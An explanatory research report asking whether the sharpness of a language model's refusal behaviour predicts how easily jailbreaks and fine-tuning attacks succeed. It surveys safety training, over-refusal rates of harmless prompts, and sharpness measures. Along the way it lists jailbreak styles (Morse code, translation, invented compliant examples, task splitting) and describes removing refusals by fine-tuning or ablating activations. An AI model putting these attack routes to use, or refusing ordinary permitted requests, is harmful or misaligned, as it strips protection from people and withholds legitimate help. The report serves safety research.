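# Does the local sharpness of a model's safety behavior predict how easily it can be attacked?

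## What would it mean for a model's safety behavior to be sharp?

A language model's safety behavior consists mainly of refusing harmful requests, which developers train it to do. This behavior is sharp if a slight change to the model or its input text alters it a great deal, and flat if it stays much the same. Researchers can measure sharpness without attacking the model, by examining only the effects of slight changes. Such an easy measurement would be valuable if it also predicted how well the model would withstand a determined attacker.

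### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text, split into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Repeating this calculation produces an answer one token at a time. The function's output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers set by training. Even small models have billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit a set of examples, and the gradient is a list of slopes that show how the loss changes with each weight. A training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

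Most of this training uses a large body of general text, and a shorter stage then teaches the model to follow instructions. Neither stage teaches the model to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model at this point will attempt anything it is able to do, which safety training is meant to change.

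The simplest form of safety training is supervised. Developers collect harmful prompts $x$, pair each with a refusal $y$, and make the refusal a little more probable at every step by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y$.

Preference optimisation adds an example of what the model should not write. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on safety training in many languages, drew its examples from the model's own output. The model answered each harmful prompt three times, and where it had produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal became the "chosen" text $y_c$ and the unsafe answer the "rejected" text $y_r$. Older methods train a second model to score such pairs and then optimise against its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model. Lambert (2025),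 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds its loss from the shift that training has caused in the log-probability of an answer, $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. For one pair, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the refusal gains more probability, relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, than the unsafe answer does. Its gradient raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the unsafe answer. The gradient is strong while the model still ranks the pair wrongly and weakens once the gap is wide.

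Supervised training and DPO can affect refusals differently. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, found that a model trained only on a small set of supervised examples also refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11%. The model still refused every harmful prompt in the test, but most of its refusals were now badly written.

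Both losses score the model at particular prompts and at its current weights, with no term for rewordings of those prompts or small changes to those weights. Refusals often carry over to these nearby cases anyway, because a training step that changes the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to similar ones. But training doesn't guarantee this, which is the reason to examine the nearby cases.

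### Where an attacker can push

A jailbreak is a prompt altered so that a safety-trained model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. A fine-tuning attack is further training that removes refusals, whether an attacker does this deliberately with harmful examples or a developer does it accidentally with harmless data. Researchers usually measure both by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

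That rate depends on how responses are judged. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic judge on 150 small models and reported an average non-refusal rate of 53% on jailbreak prompts. An audit of the judge's labels found that it had missed many refusals, and the corrected rate was 28%. Some researchers prefer a graded score that also considers whether the answer would be useful to the person asking.

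*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from tampering attacks, which change its weights or activations.

Input space is the set of texts (or images) that the model can receive. Jailbreaks are changes to this input, so anyone who can type can try one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several: putting the request in Morse code or Swahili, opening with invented examples of a compliant assistant, or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. None of these is a slight change in any obvious sense. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a sentence can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, and a request in Morse code shares no words with the original. A definition of sharpness in input space therefore has to specify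 which inputs count as near each other.

Activation space is the space of the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a prompt. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can add to these numbers or remove the component associated with refusal. Changes here are continuous, so "slightly" is easy to define. The boundary with input space is unclear for embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first turns tokens into. An attacker can alter an embedding directly, in ways that no actual text would produce. Che and colleagues count this as tampering, while Jain and colleagues append artificial embeddings to the prompt and treat the result as an adversarial input.

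Weight space is the set of all possible settings of a model's weights. Every fine-tuning attack moves the model along a path through this space, and so does pruning, which sets some weights to zero. To change the weights, an attacker needs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), a stolen copy, or a company that lets customers fine-tune its model.

Attackers succeed by all these routes. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards of open-weight models by fine-tuning. Jailbreaks are much harder to find for some models than for others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5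 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. These costs reflect the whole system, which can include filters and monitors around the model, so the sharpness of the model's own refusals could explain only part of the difference.

### The hypothesis, and a cliff

The sharpness of a safety-trained model's safety behavior is a number computed from how that behavior changes within a small distance of the model's weights $\theta_0$, or of a harmful prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that this number predicts how easily an attacker succeeds, even though the attacker can change the weights or the prompt by more than that distance.

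The problem is in the last clause, and a one-dimensional example shows it. Let the margin be the amount by which a model favors refusing over complying, and let $t$ be how far the attacker has pushed. The attack succeeds when the margin reaches zero. Suppose one model's margin is $4 - 0.02t^2$ and a second model's is $4 - 0.02t^2 - (t/3)^{20}$. At $t = 0$ the two margins have the same value, slope and curvature, and they still differ by less than 0.001 at $t = 2$. Yet the first model holds until $t$ is about 14, while the second model's margin drops steeply and reaches zero at about 3.2.

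So the hypothesis cannot be a truth about functions in general. It has to be an empirical claim about trained networks, namely that their cliffs tend to announce themselves nearby. (A proof is possible where someone can also bound how fast the slope changes along the whole way, but that takes more than a local measurement.)

Jain and colleagues found that a model's safety behavior can be flat around unsafe inputs and still fail under attack. They trained a small model on an artificial language with safe and unsafe instructions, then applied several kinds of safety training. Afterwards, the model's output was flatter, meaning less sensitive to small changes in the unsafe inputs. Jailbreaks still worked on the DPO-trained version between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the type of jailbreak. The successful ones produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so the flatness around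 the unsafe inputs did not stop them. The experiments also give some support to the hypothesis that sharpness predicts vulnerability, since the training methods that lowered sensitivity most also produced the models that were hardest to break.

### What "predicts" could mean

Those two results do not conflict, because they concern different predictions. Three are worth keeping apart.

**Across models**, the claim is that sharper models are easier to break. Testing it requires many models that differ in sharpness but are otherwise similar, which is hard to arrange. Chang and colleagues built 150 models of 1 billion weights each. They used 25 collections of pretraining text, did three pretraining runs per collection, and safety-trained each resulting model twice, separately, with the same examples in a different order. The choice of text explained about half of the variance in how often a model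 broke, the pretraining run explained another 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples explained the remaining 19%, though the margins of error on all these shares are wide. When they compared two collections using only one model from each, they ranked the collections in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. A study that compares one flat model with one sharp model therefore provides very little evidence. Most direct measurements of sharpness also come from open-weight models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, and patterns among those may not extend to the largest systems.

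**Across prompts**, the claim is that attacks on a single model succeed at the prompts around which its refusals are steep. Chang and colleagues recorded how often each model answered each of some 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Between two models with different pretraining text, these rates correlated at 0.78 after a correction for sampling noise. A researcher can therefore forecast fairly well which prompts will break a model by looking up which prompts broke another one of the same size and safety training, without measuring sharpness. Any measure of sharpness ought to predict better than this. Between two models from the same pretraining run, safety-trained separately, the rates correlated at 0.98. Something particular to a given set of weights could account for the difference between 0.78 and 0.98. Sharpness is such a property, but no one has shown that it explains the difference.

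**Over training**, the claim is that sharpness changes before fine-tuning makes refusals fail, early enough to serve as a warning. If the two only change together, sharpness is another way to detect the damage but doesn't predict it. The number of training steps is an obvious alternative predictor, since it also rises as refusals disappear.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, safety training might reduce sharpness across a group of models and make them harder to attack on average, while the sharpness at a given prompt does not help predict which jailbreak will work. The space in which sharpness is measured also matters. Someone who uses sharpness in weight space to predict jailbreaks needs a reason to think that vulnerability to weight changes and vulnerability to jailbreaks go together.

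### What a useful predictor has to do

To use a published correlation between sharpness and attack success as a forecast, we need to know, among other things, that it holds on attacks that weren't used to choose the sharpness measure. Che and colleagues stress that testing a model with prompts gives only a lower bound on its worst behavior, since nobody can search all possible prompts. They therefore kept five input attacks out of the defenses' training and used them as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet. The ranking of attacks also changes from model to model. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models pretrained in separate runs on the same text, and the best of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs. A sharpness measure tuned to the top attack on one model could therefore easily measure only vulnerability to that attack.

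A sharpness measure should also predict how easily a model can be attacked better than simpler measures do. General capability is a weak predictor. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reports an $R^2$ of 0.097 between capability and jailbreak resistance, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Refusal confidence is a much harder baseline to beat. This is the margin itself, or the probability that the model gives to refusing before anyone attacks it. If the margin falls in a roughly straight line, the distance to failure is the margin divided by the slope, so a model with a margin of 4 can be pushed four times as far before it fails as an equally steep model with a margin of 1. A study that compares slopes and ignores margins may credit sharpness with differences that confidence alone would predict.

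The hardest requirement is that the forecast still hold when the attacker knows about it. Research on defenses against fine-tuning shows how much difference this can make. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defenses last only several hundred when outsiders test them. The researchers also ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, with 40 settings for each pair of attack and model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the worst case for every model was above 0.74, including the five models with special defenses.

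An attacker who tries 40 settings is looking for the direction in which the smallest change breaks the model's safety behavior. A sharpness measure that averages over random directions may never sample that direction. Developers could also make the measure unreliable by training a model to score well at the particular point where people measure it. A good score can also reflect lost ability. One of the defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested, trained with a method called TAR, was less harmful in the worst case by 0.12. But even before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended original.

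## How is sharpness measured, and when is the number meaningful?

### Five measures and what they cost

Measuring sharpness in weight space starts with a loss $L(\theta)$ on a fixed set of examples. For safety behavior, these could be harmful prompts paired with refusals. If the weights move by a small amount $\delta$, the loss changes by roughly

$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\;\approx\; g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

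where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so only the second term matters. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}(H)$, adds up the curvature along every axis.

The trace and the largest eigenvalue can rank models differently. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) points out that the largest eigenvalue lies between the trace divided by the number of weights and the trace itself. For a model with a billion weights, the upper bound is a billion times the lower one. A model with one very steep direction can have the same trace as a model that curves gently in every direction, but an attacker would much prefer the first.

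Two other measures move the weights by a finite amount $\rho$ instead of taking derivatives. In their plain form, the definitions that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) use in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* are

$$S_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\rho^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\big],\qquad S_{\max}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta).$$

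Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in loss under Gaussian noise of scale $\rho$, and worst-case sharpness, $S_{\max}$, is the largest rise within a ball of radius $\rho$. As $\rho$ shrinks, the average approaches $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss, because the gradient term averages to zero over random steps. The worst case approaches $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H)$ only at a minimum. Elsewhere the gradient $g$ dominates, and $S_{\max}$ is about $\rho\|g\|$, which measures slope rather than curvature. A safety-trained model may not be at a minimum of the refusal loss a researcher later chooses, so it's worth checking whether a reported $S_{\max}$ reflects slope or curvature.

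These measures differ a lot in how much computation they need. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to write out, but software can multiply it by a vector without doing so. Repeating this multiplication (by power iteration or the Lanczos method) gives the largest eigenvalue, and averaging $v^\top Hv$ over random vectors $v$ (Hutchinson's method) gives the trace. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) report in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that finding the eigenvalue can take hundreds of iterations and may still fail to converge, and that the fast attention code in modern models usually lacks the second derivatives it needs. Most studies have therefore used models with about 10 million weights. The noise average needs only forward passes (ordinary runs of the model), while the worst case needs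 a search by gradient ascent. About 20 steps usually suffice, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, but the true worst case may be worse than the one the search finds.

Kalra and colleagues measure sharpness without computing the Hessian. They take the direction of the next training step and find the smallest step size $\eta_c$ at which the loss would go up, doubling or halving the step until they have bracketed it and then bisecting. They define "critical sharpness" as $2/\eta_c$. Measuring it takes five or six forward passes, and they tracked it in an open model with 7 billion weights. It describes only the direction of the training step, which may not be the sharpest one. The direction can also come from a different loss than the one being measured, which let them find how far fine-tuning on mathematics could move a model before its loss on the pretraining data rose. Replacing the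 pretraining loss with a refusal loss would give a test, taking little compute, of whether harmless fine-tuning is about to damage safety.

The fifth measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix,

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big].$$

Here the answers $y$ come from the model itself, so no one has to supply correct ones. When the weights move by $\delta$, the model's output distribution moves by approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Computing $F$ requires only first derivatives, but it takes a separate gradient for every sampled answer.

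For a model trained on the loss $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are close relatives. For a single predicted token,

$$H=F+\sum_j (p_j-y_j)\,\nabla^2 z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the model's raw score for token $j$, $p_j$ is the resulting probability, and $y_j$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. The extra term vanishes if the scores are linear in the weights, as they are in the last layer. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive the last-layer Hessian as $(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)\otimes\phi\phi^\top$, where $\phi$ is the layer's input, and the target $y$ appears nowhere in it. The extra term also averages out if the targets occur as often as the model predicts. So the two matrices agree well for a model that fits its examples. They can differ a great deal for a model that confidently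 complies where the target is a refusal, which is the condition a successful attack leaves it in. The Fisher matrix also makes no distinction between a change that turns refusals into compliance and one that merely rewords them.

### Flat minima and SAM

Interest in flatness comes from research on generalisation, which is how well a model performs on data it wasn't trained on. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region don't have to be exact, so the network can be described more briefly, and they argued that this should reduce overfitting. Twenty years later Keskar and colleagues observed that training with large batches (averaging over many examples at each step) led to sharper minima and higher test error.

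Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a training method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. SAM minimises the worst loss nearby, $\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon)$, in place of the loss at $\theta$. Each update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights.
2. Climb to $\theta+\hat\epsilon$, where $\hat\epsilon=\rho\,g/\|g\|$. This is a one-step guess at the worst nearby point.
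3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to $\theta$ and apply the second gradient there.

Each SAM update therefore requires two gradient computations instead of one. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for twice as many passes over the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SAM still cut one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. They also proved that the highest training loss among nearby weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights, is an upper bound on the loss on new data. The exact form of that term depends on details of the proof, and in practice they replaced it with a standard penalty on large weights, so the theorem is more a motivation for SAM than a guarantee of its results.

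Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that penalising a quantity can improve training even if that quantity fails to rank finished models. SAM's success therefore doesn't establish that measured sharpness predicts anything.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the same network can be flat or sharp depending on how its weights are written down. Their argument uses the ReLU, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10.

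Take the smallest possible two-layer network, $f(x)=w_2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, with one training example: input 1, target 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$ for positive $w_1$. The weights $(1,1)$ fit the example perfectly. So do $(10,\,0.1)$, and the two networks give the same output for every input. At any such minimum the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_{(1,1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_{(10,\,0.1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&1\\1&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

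From the first network to the second, curvature falls 100-fold for the first weight and rises 100-fold for the second weight. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace both rise from 2 to 100.01. The second network is also more sensitive to a finite change in the second weight. Adding 0.1 to that weight raises the loss to 0.005 in the first network and to 0.5 in the second network.

Rescaling the weights by larger factors can make the measured sharpness arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues prove this for every ReLU network with one hidden layer whose Hessian isn't zero at the minimum. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber instead define flatness by the volume of the region around a minimum where the error is nearly constant. That volume is infinite for every such minimum, apart from trivial ones, so their definition makes them all equally flat. The largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix has the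 same problem as that of the Hessian, because rescaling the weights changes both matrices in exactly the same way.

This is a serious problem for jailbreaks, because the two networks respond identically to every prompt, so any jailbreak that works on one works on the other, whatever their sharpness. Uncorrected sharpness may be more informative about fine-tuning attacks that use a fixed training recipe, since plain gradient descent with a given step size changes the second network's output 100 times as fast through $w_2$ as it changes the first network's. However, an attacker who is free to choose the step size can undo much of the difference. Kalra and colleagues note that gradient descent becomes unstable once its step size exceeds about $2/\lambda_{\max}$. For Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the relevant curvature is that of a "preconditioned" Hessian, rescaled to match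 Adam's step for each weight. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses the word sharpness for the largest eigenvalue of either the ordinary or the preconditioned Hessian.

### Repairs

Adaptive sharpness lets each weight move in proportion to its size. In the example, we multiply each weight's curvature by the square of the weight, which gives 1 for both weights in both networks ($0.01\times10^2$ and $100\times0.1^2$ in the second). Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, proved that the measure stays the same under any rescaling of this kind. Across networks trained with different settings, adaptive sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.636 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with 0.174 for ordinary sharpness. Their algorithm, ASAM, changes only SAM's climbing step, which becomes $\hat\epsilon=\rho\,T^2g/\|Tg\|$, where $T$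 is the diagonal matrix of weight sizes, so large weights move further than small ones.

Adaptive sharpness still changes when someone multiplies the network's final scores by a constant. This leaves the top answer as it was and makes the model more confident, and once the training examples are all correct, it drives both the loss and the sharpness towards zero. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes the effect. (Confidence can make a model look flat in other ways too, which matters for altered inputs.)

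The weights of a transformer, the architecture behind language models, can also change in another way without affecting its output. Attention layers compare tokens using the product of two weight matrices, $W_QW_K^\top$. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $A$ leaves that product unchanged. Adaptive sharpness corrects for stretching but not for the mixing of columns that a general $A$ produces. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measure sharpness along curved paths between such points. They call this geodesic sharpness. The same kind of change is possible in LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning language models by adding the product of two small matrices to each large one. Many fine-tuning attacks use LoRA, yet *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization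 in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that hardly anyone has studied how sharpness relates to generalisation with LoRA.

A separate repair, relative flatness, looks at one layer only. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, define it as

$$\kappa(w)=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\operatorname{tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $w_s$ is a row of the layer's weight matrix and $H_{s,s'}$ is the block of the Hessian for two rows. (Despite its name, a larger value means a sharper model.) Rescaling whole layers leaves it unchanged, as does rescaling most individual neurons. The neurons that feed the chosen layer are an exception and need a normalising step first. Petzka and colleagues also identify conditions under which flatness should imply generalisation: the model must be at a minimum, the training data must be representative, and small changes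 to the model's internal features must not change the correct answer. That last condition is plausible for photographs of cats. It's less obviously true of prompts, where a few words can separate a chemistry question from a request for a weapon.

Invariance removes only one source of error. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls it necessary but not sufficient, since several invariant measures differ in how well they track generalisation. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) uses a fully corrected measure to prove a chain of implications from stable training to generalisation, but notes that when flatness does correlate with generalisation, it is unclear whether the raw or the corrected geometry is responsible.

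### Does sharpness track generalisation?

Researchers have tested sharpness most thoroughly as a predictor of how well a model generalises to new data, which is different from how well it withstands an attacker. The results show how easily a correlation can mislead.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in several large groups of models and compared it with test error using a rank correlation $\tau$. This is the share of model pairs that have the same order on both measures minus the share that have opposite orders. If flatter models generalise better, $\tau$ should be clearly positive.

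| Models | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and similar settings | $\tau$ near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length and other settings | No useful prediction on ordinary test images; flatter models did worse on several unusual image sets |
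| 50 BERT language models, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | $\tau$ at most 0.04 |
| 200 convolutional networks (ResNets) trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | $\tau$ of 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | $\tau$ as low as −0.68 |

The BERT result is the most relevant to refusals because those models differed only by chance. Their error on one test set ranged from 45% to 95%, yet sharpness did not predict which models would do badly.

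The ResNet results may explain how earlier studies found strong correlations. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones generalised better, but this did not hold when Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled the groups. They also found that sharpness closely followed the learning rate, and a higher learning rate helps generalisation in some settings and hurts it in others. A study of safety-trained models faces the same problem. If one developer used a higher learning rate than another, sharpness might correlate with attack success only because both depend on the training recipe.

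They also analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of those values. Even in this simple model, the right definition depends on the data. The sum is a good guide to generalisation if only a few inputs matter, and the largest value is a better guide if they all do.

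Later work has revised this picture without restoring the original claim. Da Silva and colleagues found that geodesic sharpness correlated more strongly with generalisation than adaptive sharpness did. The correlation went from −0.41 to about −0.7 on ImageNet, and from 0.06 to between 0.28 and 0.38 on the sentence task. Correcting for symmetry evidently recovers a signal, but the sign is negative for the images and positive for the text, so someone with a new kind of model wouldn't know in advance whether high sharpness indicated good or bad generalisation.

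Cheng and colleagues argue that sharpness needs to be paired with a measure of the model's size or complexity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) explains that this pairing also weakens the rescaling objection, because simple rescalings that lower sharpness often raise the size of the weights. Cheng and colleagues took every pair of networks in which one was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network nevertheless had the larger gap between test and training loss. For one group of ResNets, with weight size as the measure of complexity, this happened 49.5% of the time when they measured sharpness by the Hessian trace, which is about chance. When they used the average loss rise under large random changes, it happened 3.4% of the time. The choice between trace and largest eigenvalue usually mattered much less than the size of the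 perturbation. For one group of WideResNets, however, the failure rate was 31.3% even with large perturbations and a more robust measure of complexity.

These were mostly image classifiers, but the result about perturbation size matters for the cliff problem because larger perturbations are more likely to reach a cliff. In the earlier example of two margins, nothing measured at $t=2$ revealed the cliff, while at $t=3$ the second model's margin was already lower by 1. However, larger perturbations are hardly local. In the successful measurements, each weight typically moved by about half its own size, and a test that disturbs a model this much is already close to an attack.

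### Likelihood or refusal?

Two researchers who perturb the same model by the same amount can see differently shaped landscapes if one records the loss and the other records whether the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses whenever its margin $m$ is positive, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, the negative log-probability of refusing. If a change to the weights cuts the margin from 4 to 1, the loss rises 17-fold, from 0.018 to 0.313, but the model still refuses. If another change cuts the margin from 0.1 to −0.1, the loss rises only from 0.64 to 0.74, but the model stops refusing.

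A smooth likelihood shows damage long before behavior changes, including damage that never affects behavior. A yes-or-no score stays constant until the behavior changes, then jumps. Its gradient and Hessian are zero wherever they exist, so sharpness measures based on them are useless, and only finite perturbations can reveal a change. Averaging over many prompts or random weight changes smooths out the jump, which is how the VISAGE score for safety basins can work with yes-or-no judgements. But the score can still stay flat over a wide range of weight changes while the safety margin steadily shrinks.

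Walter and colleagues connect the two kinds of score. With $k$ possible answers, if the loss rises by more than $\log k$, the original answer's probability must be below $1/k$, so the model's top answer must have changed. A much smaller rise can also change the answer if the model was unsure to begin with.

Refusals are harder to score than image labels. A model can refuse in thousands of ways, so the loss on one particular refusal goes up if the model becomes more likely to use another wording. A yes-or-no score avoids this problem but depends on the judge, and the audit by Chang and colleagues showed that an automatic judge can miss many refusals. Large random changes to the weights make judging less reliable, because they can turn a model's answers into gibberish. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases will count gibberish as a successful attack. The landscape will then show a cliff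 where the model stopped writing coherently, even if it would never have given a harmful answer.

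## Does a flat minimum make a network robust to altered inputs?

Flatness concerns changes to the weights, while a jailbreak changes only the input, but researchers have long suspected that flat networks also resist altered inputs. They have studied this mostly with image classifiers, because a pixel, unlike a word, can change by a tiny amount. Their attacks produce adversarial examples, which are images that the network misclassifies after changes a person would hardly notice.

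### Trading an input change for a weight change

The suspicion has a sound basis in linear models. Take a model whose score is $w\cdot x$, with weights $(3,-1)$ and input $(2,1)$. The score is 5. An attacker who lowers the first input by 0.2 brings it down to 4.4. Leaving the input alone and changing the weights to $(2.76,-1.12)$ also gives 4.4. In general,

$$w\cdot(x+d)=\Big(w+\frac{w\cdot d}{\|x\|^2}\,x\Big)\cdot x,$$

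so every input change $d$ has a matching weight change, of size at most $\|w\|\|d\|/\|x\|$. If the loss on this example stays flat out to that distance in weight space, the attacker's change to the input can't raise it either. Walter and colleagues start from an informal version of this argument and then ask how much of it survives in a real network.

Even in the linear case, the loss averaged over a dataset can look flat while a single example is fragile. An attacker tailors the change to one input, and the matching weight change may hardly affect the others. The new weights, for example, give a different input, $(1,-2)$, a score of 5, as the old ones did. The argument therefore works only if the loss is flat for each example separately.

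Depth adds a bigger problem. Most of a deep classifier is a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer $W$ then turns the features into scores. That last step is linear, so a change in the features still has a matching change in $W$. But the attacker changes the input, and $\phi$ can magnify a tiny input change into a large feature change. The largest factor by which it can stretch a distance is its Lipschitz constant, $L$. Someone who measures only the flatness of the last layer learns nothing about $L$. (The first layer is also linear in its input, so the trade can be made there instead, an idea that returns later for language-model embeddings.)

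### Flatness among adversarially trained networks

The early evidence for a link comes from networks that had already learned to resist attack. In adversarial training, each step first alters the training images to raise the loss as much as possible, within a limit $\epsilon$, and then trains on the altered images. The network therefore minimises the robust loss,

$$\rho(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

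The usual limit for CIFAR-10 lets every colour value move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained a ResNet-18 that, by the end of training, correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. To see whether flatness was related to this gap, they moved the weights in random directions and generated new attacks at each point. The loss on attacked images was flat around the weights until about epoch 103 of 200, when test robustness peaked. After that, the loss became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened.

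Their remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, first alters the images, then shifts each layer's weights by up to about 1% of their size in the direction that most raises the robust loss. The rest of the update works as in SAM. On the ResNet-18, robustness at the end of training rose from 44.4% to 54.7%. The gain was smaller at each run's best checkpoint, from 52.8% to 55.4%. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) therefore attributes the benefit mainly to less overfitting.

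A flatter landscape did not always make the network more robust. Wu and colleagues got their flattest landscape with a larger weight perturbation, but robustness fell on both training and test data. Among the methods they compared, stopping training early gave the flattest landscape but not the most robust network. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* also found that large weight perturbations reduce robustness, and suggests that resisting weight changes uses capacity that the network needs to resist altered images.

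Wu and colleagues had judged flatness by looking at plots. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured it in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with about twenty methods and many settings, and added pre-trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in robust loss under ten random weight changes of up to half of each layer's size. Their worst-case measure uses the most damaging change found by a search within 0.075% of each layer's size. Both limits are relative to layer size, which deals with the rescaling objection. They compared these measures with the robust loss on test images.

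| Measure of flatness | Correlation with robust loss |
|---|---|
| Robust loss, random weight changes | 0.85 (0.87 by rank) |
| Robust loss, worst weight change found | 0.54 |
| Ordinary loss, random weight changes | 0.27 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian | No correlation found |

People cite the first row as evidence that flat networks are robust, and the result is strong. But measuring the flatness of the robust loss requires attacking the network at every set of perturbed weights, and anyone who can do that can simply attack the original network and count the failures. The measure in the third row needs no attack, which is the reason to use a sharpness measure at all, but its correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

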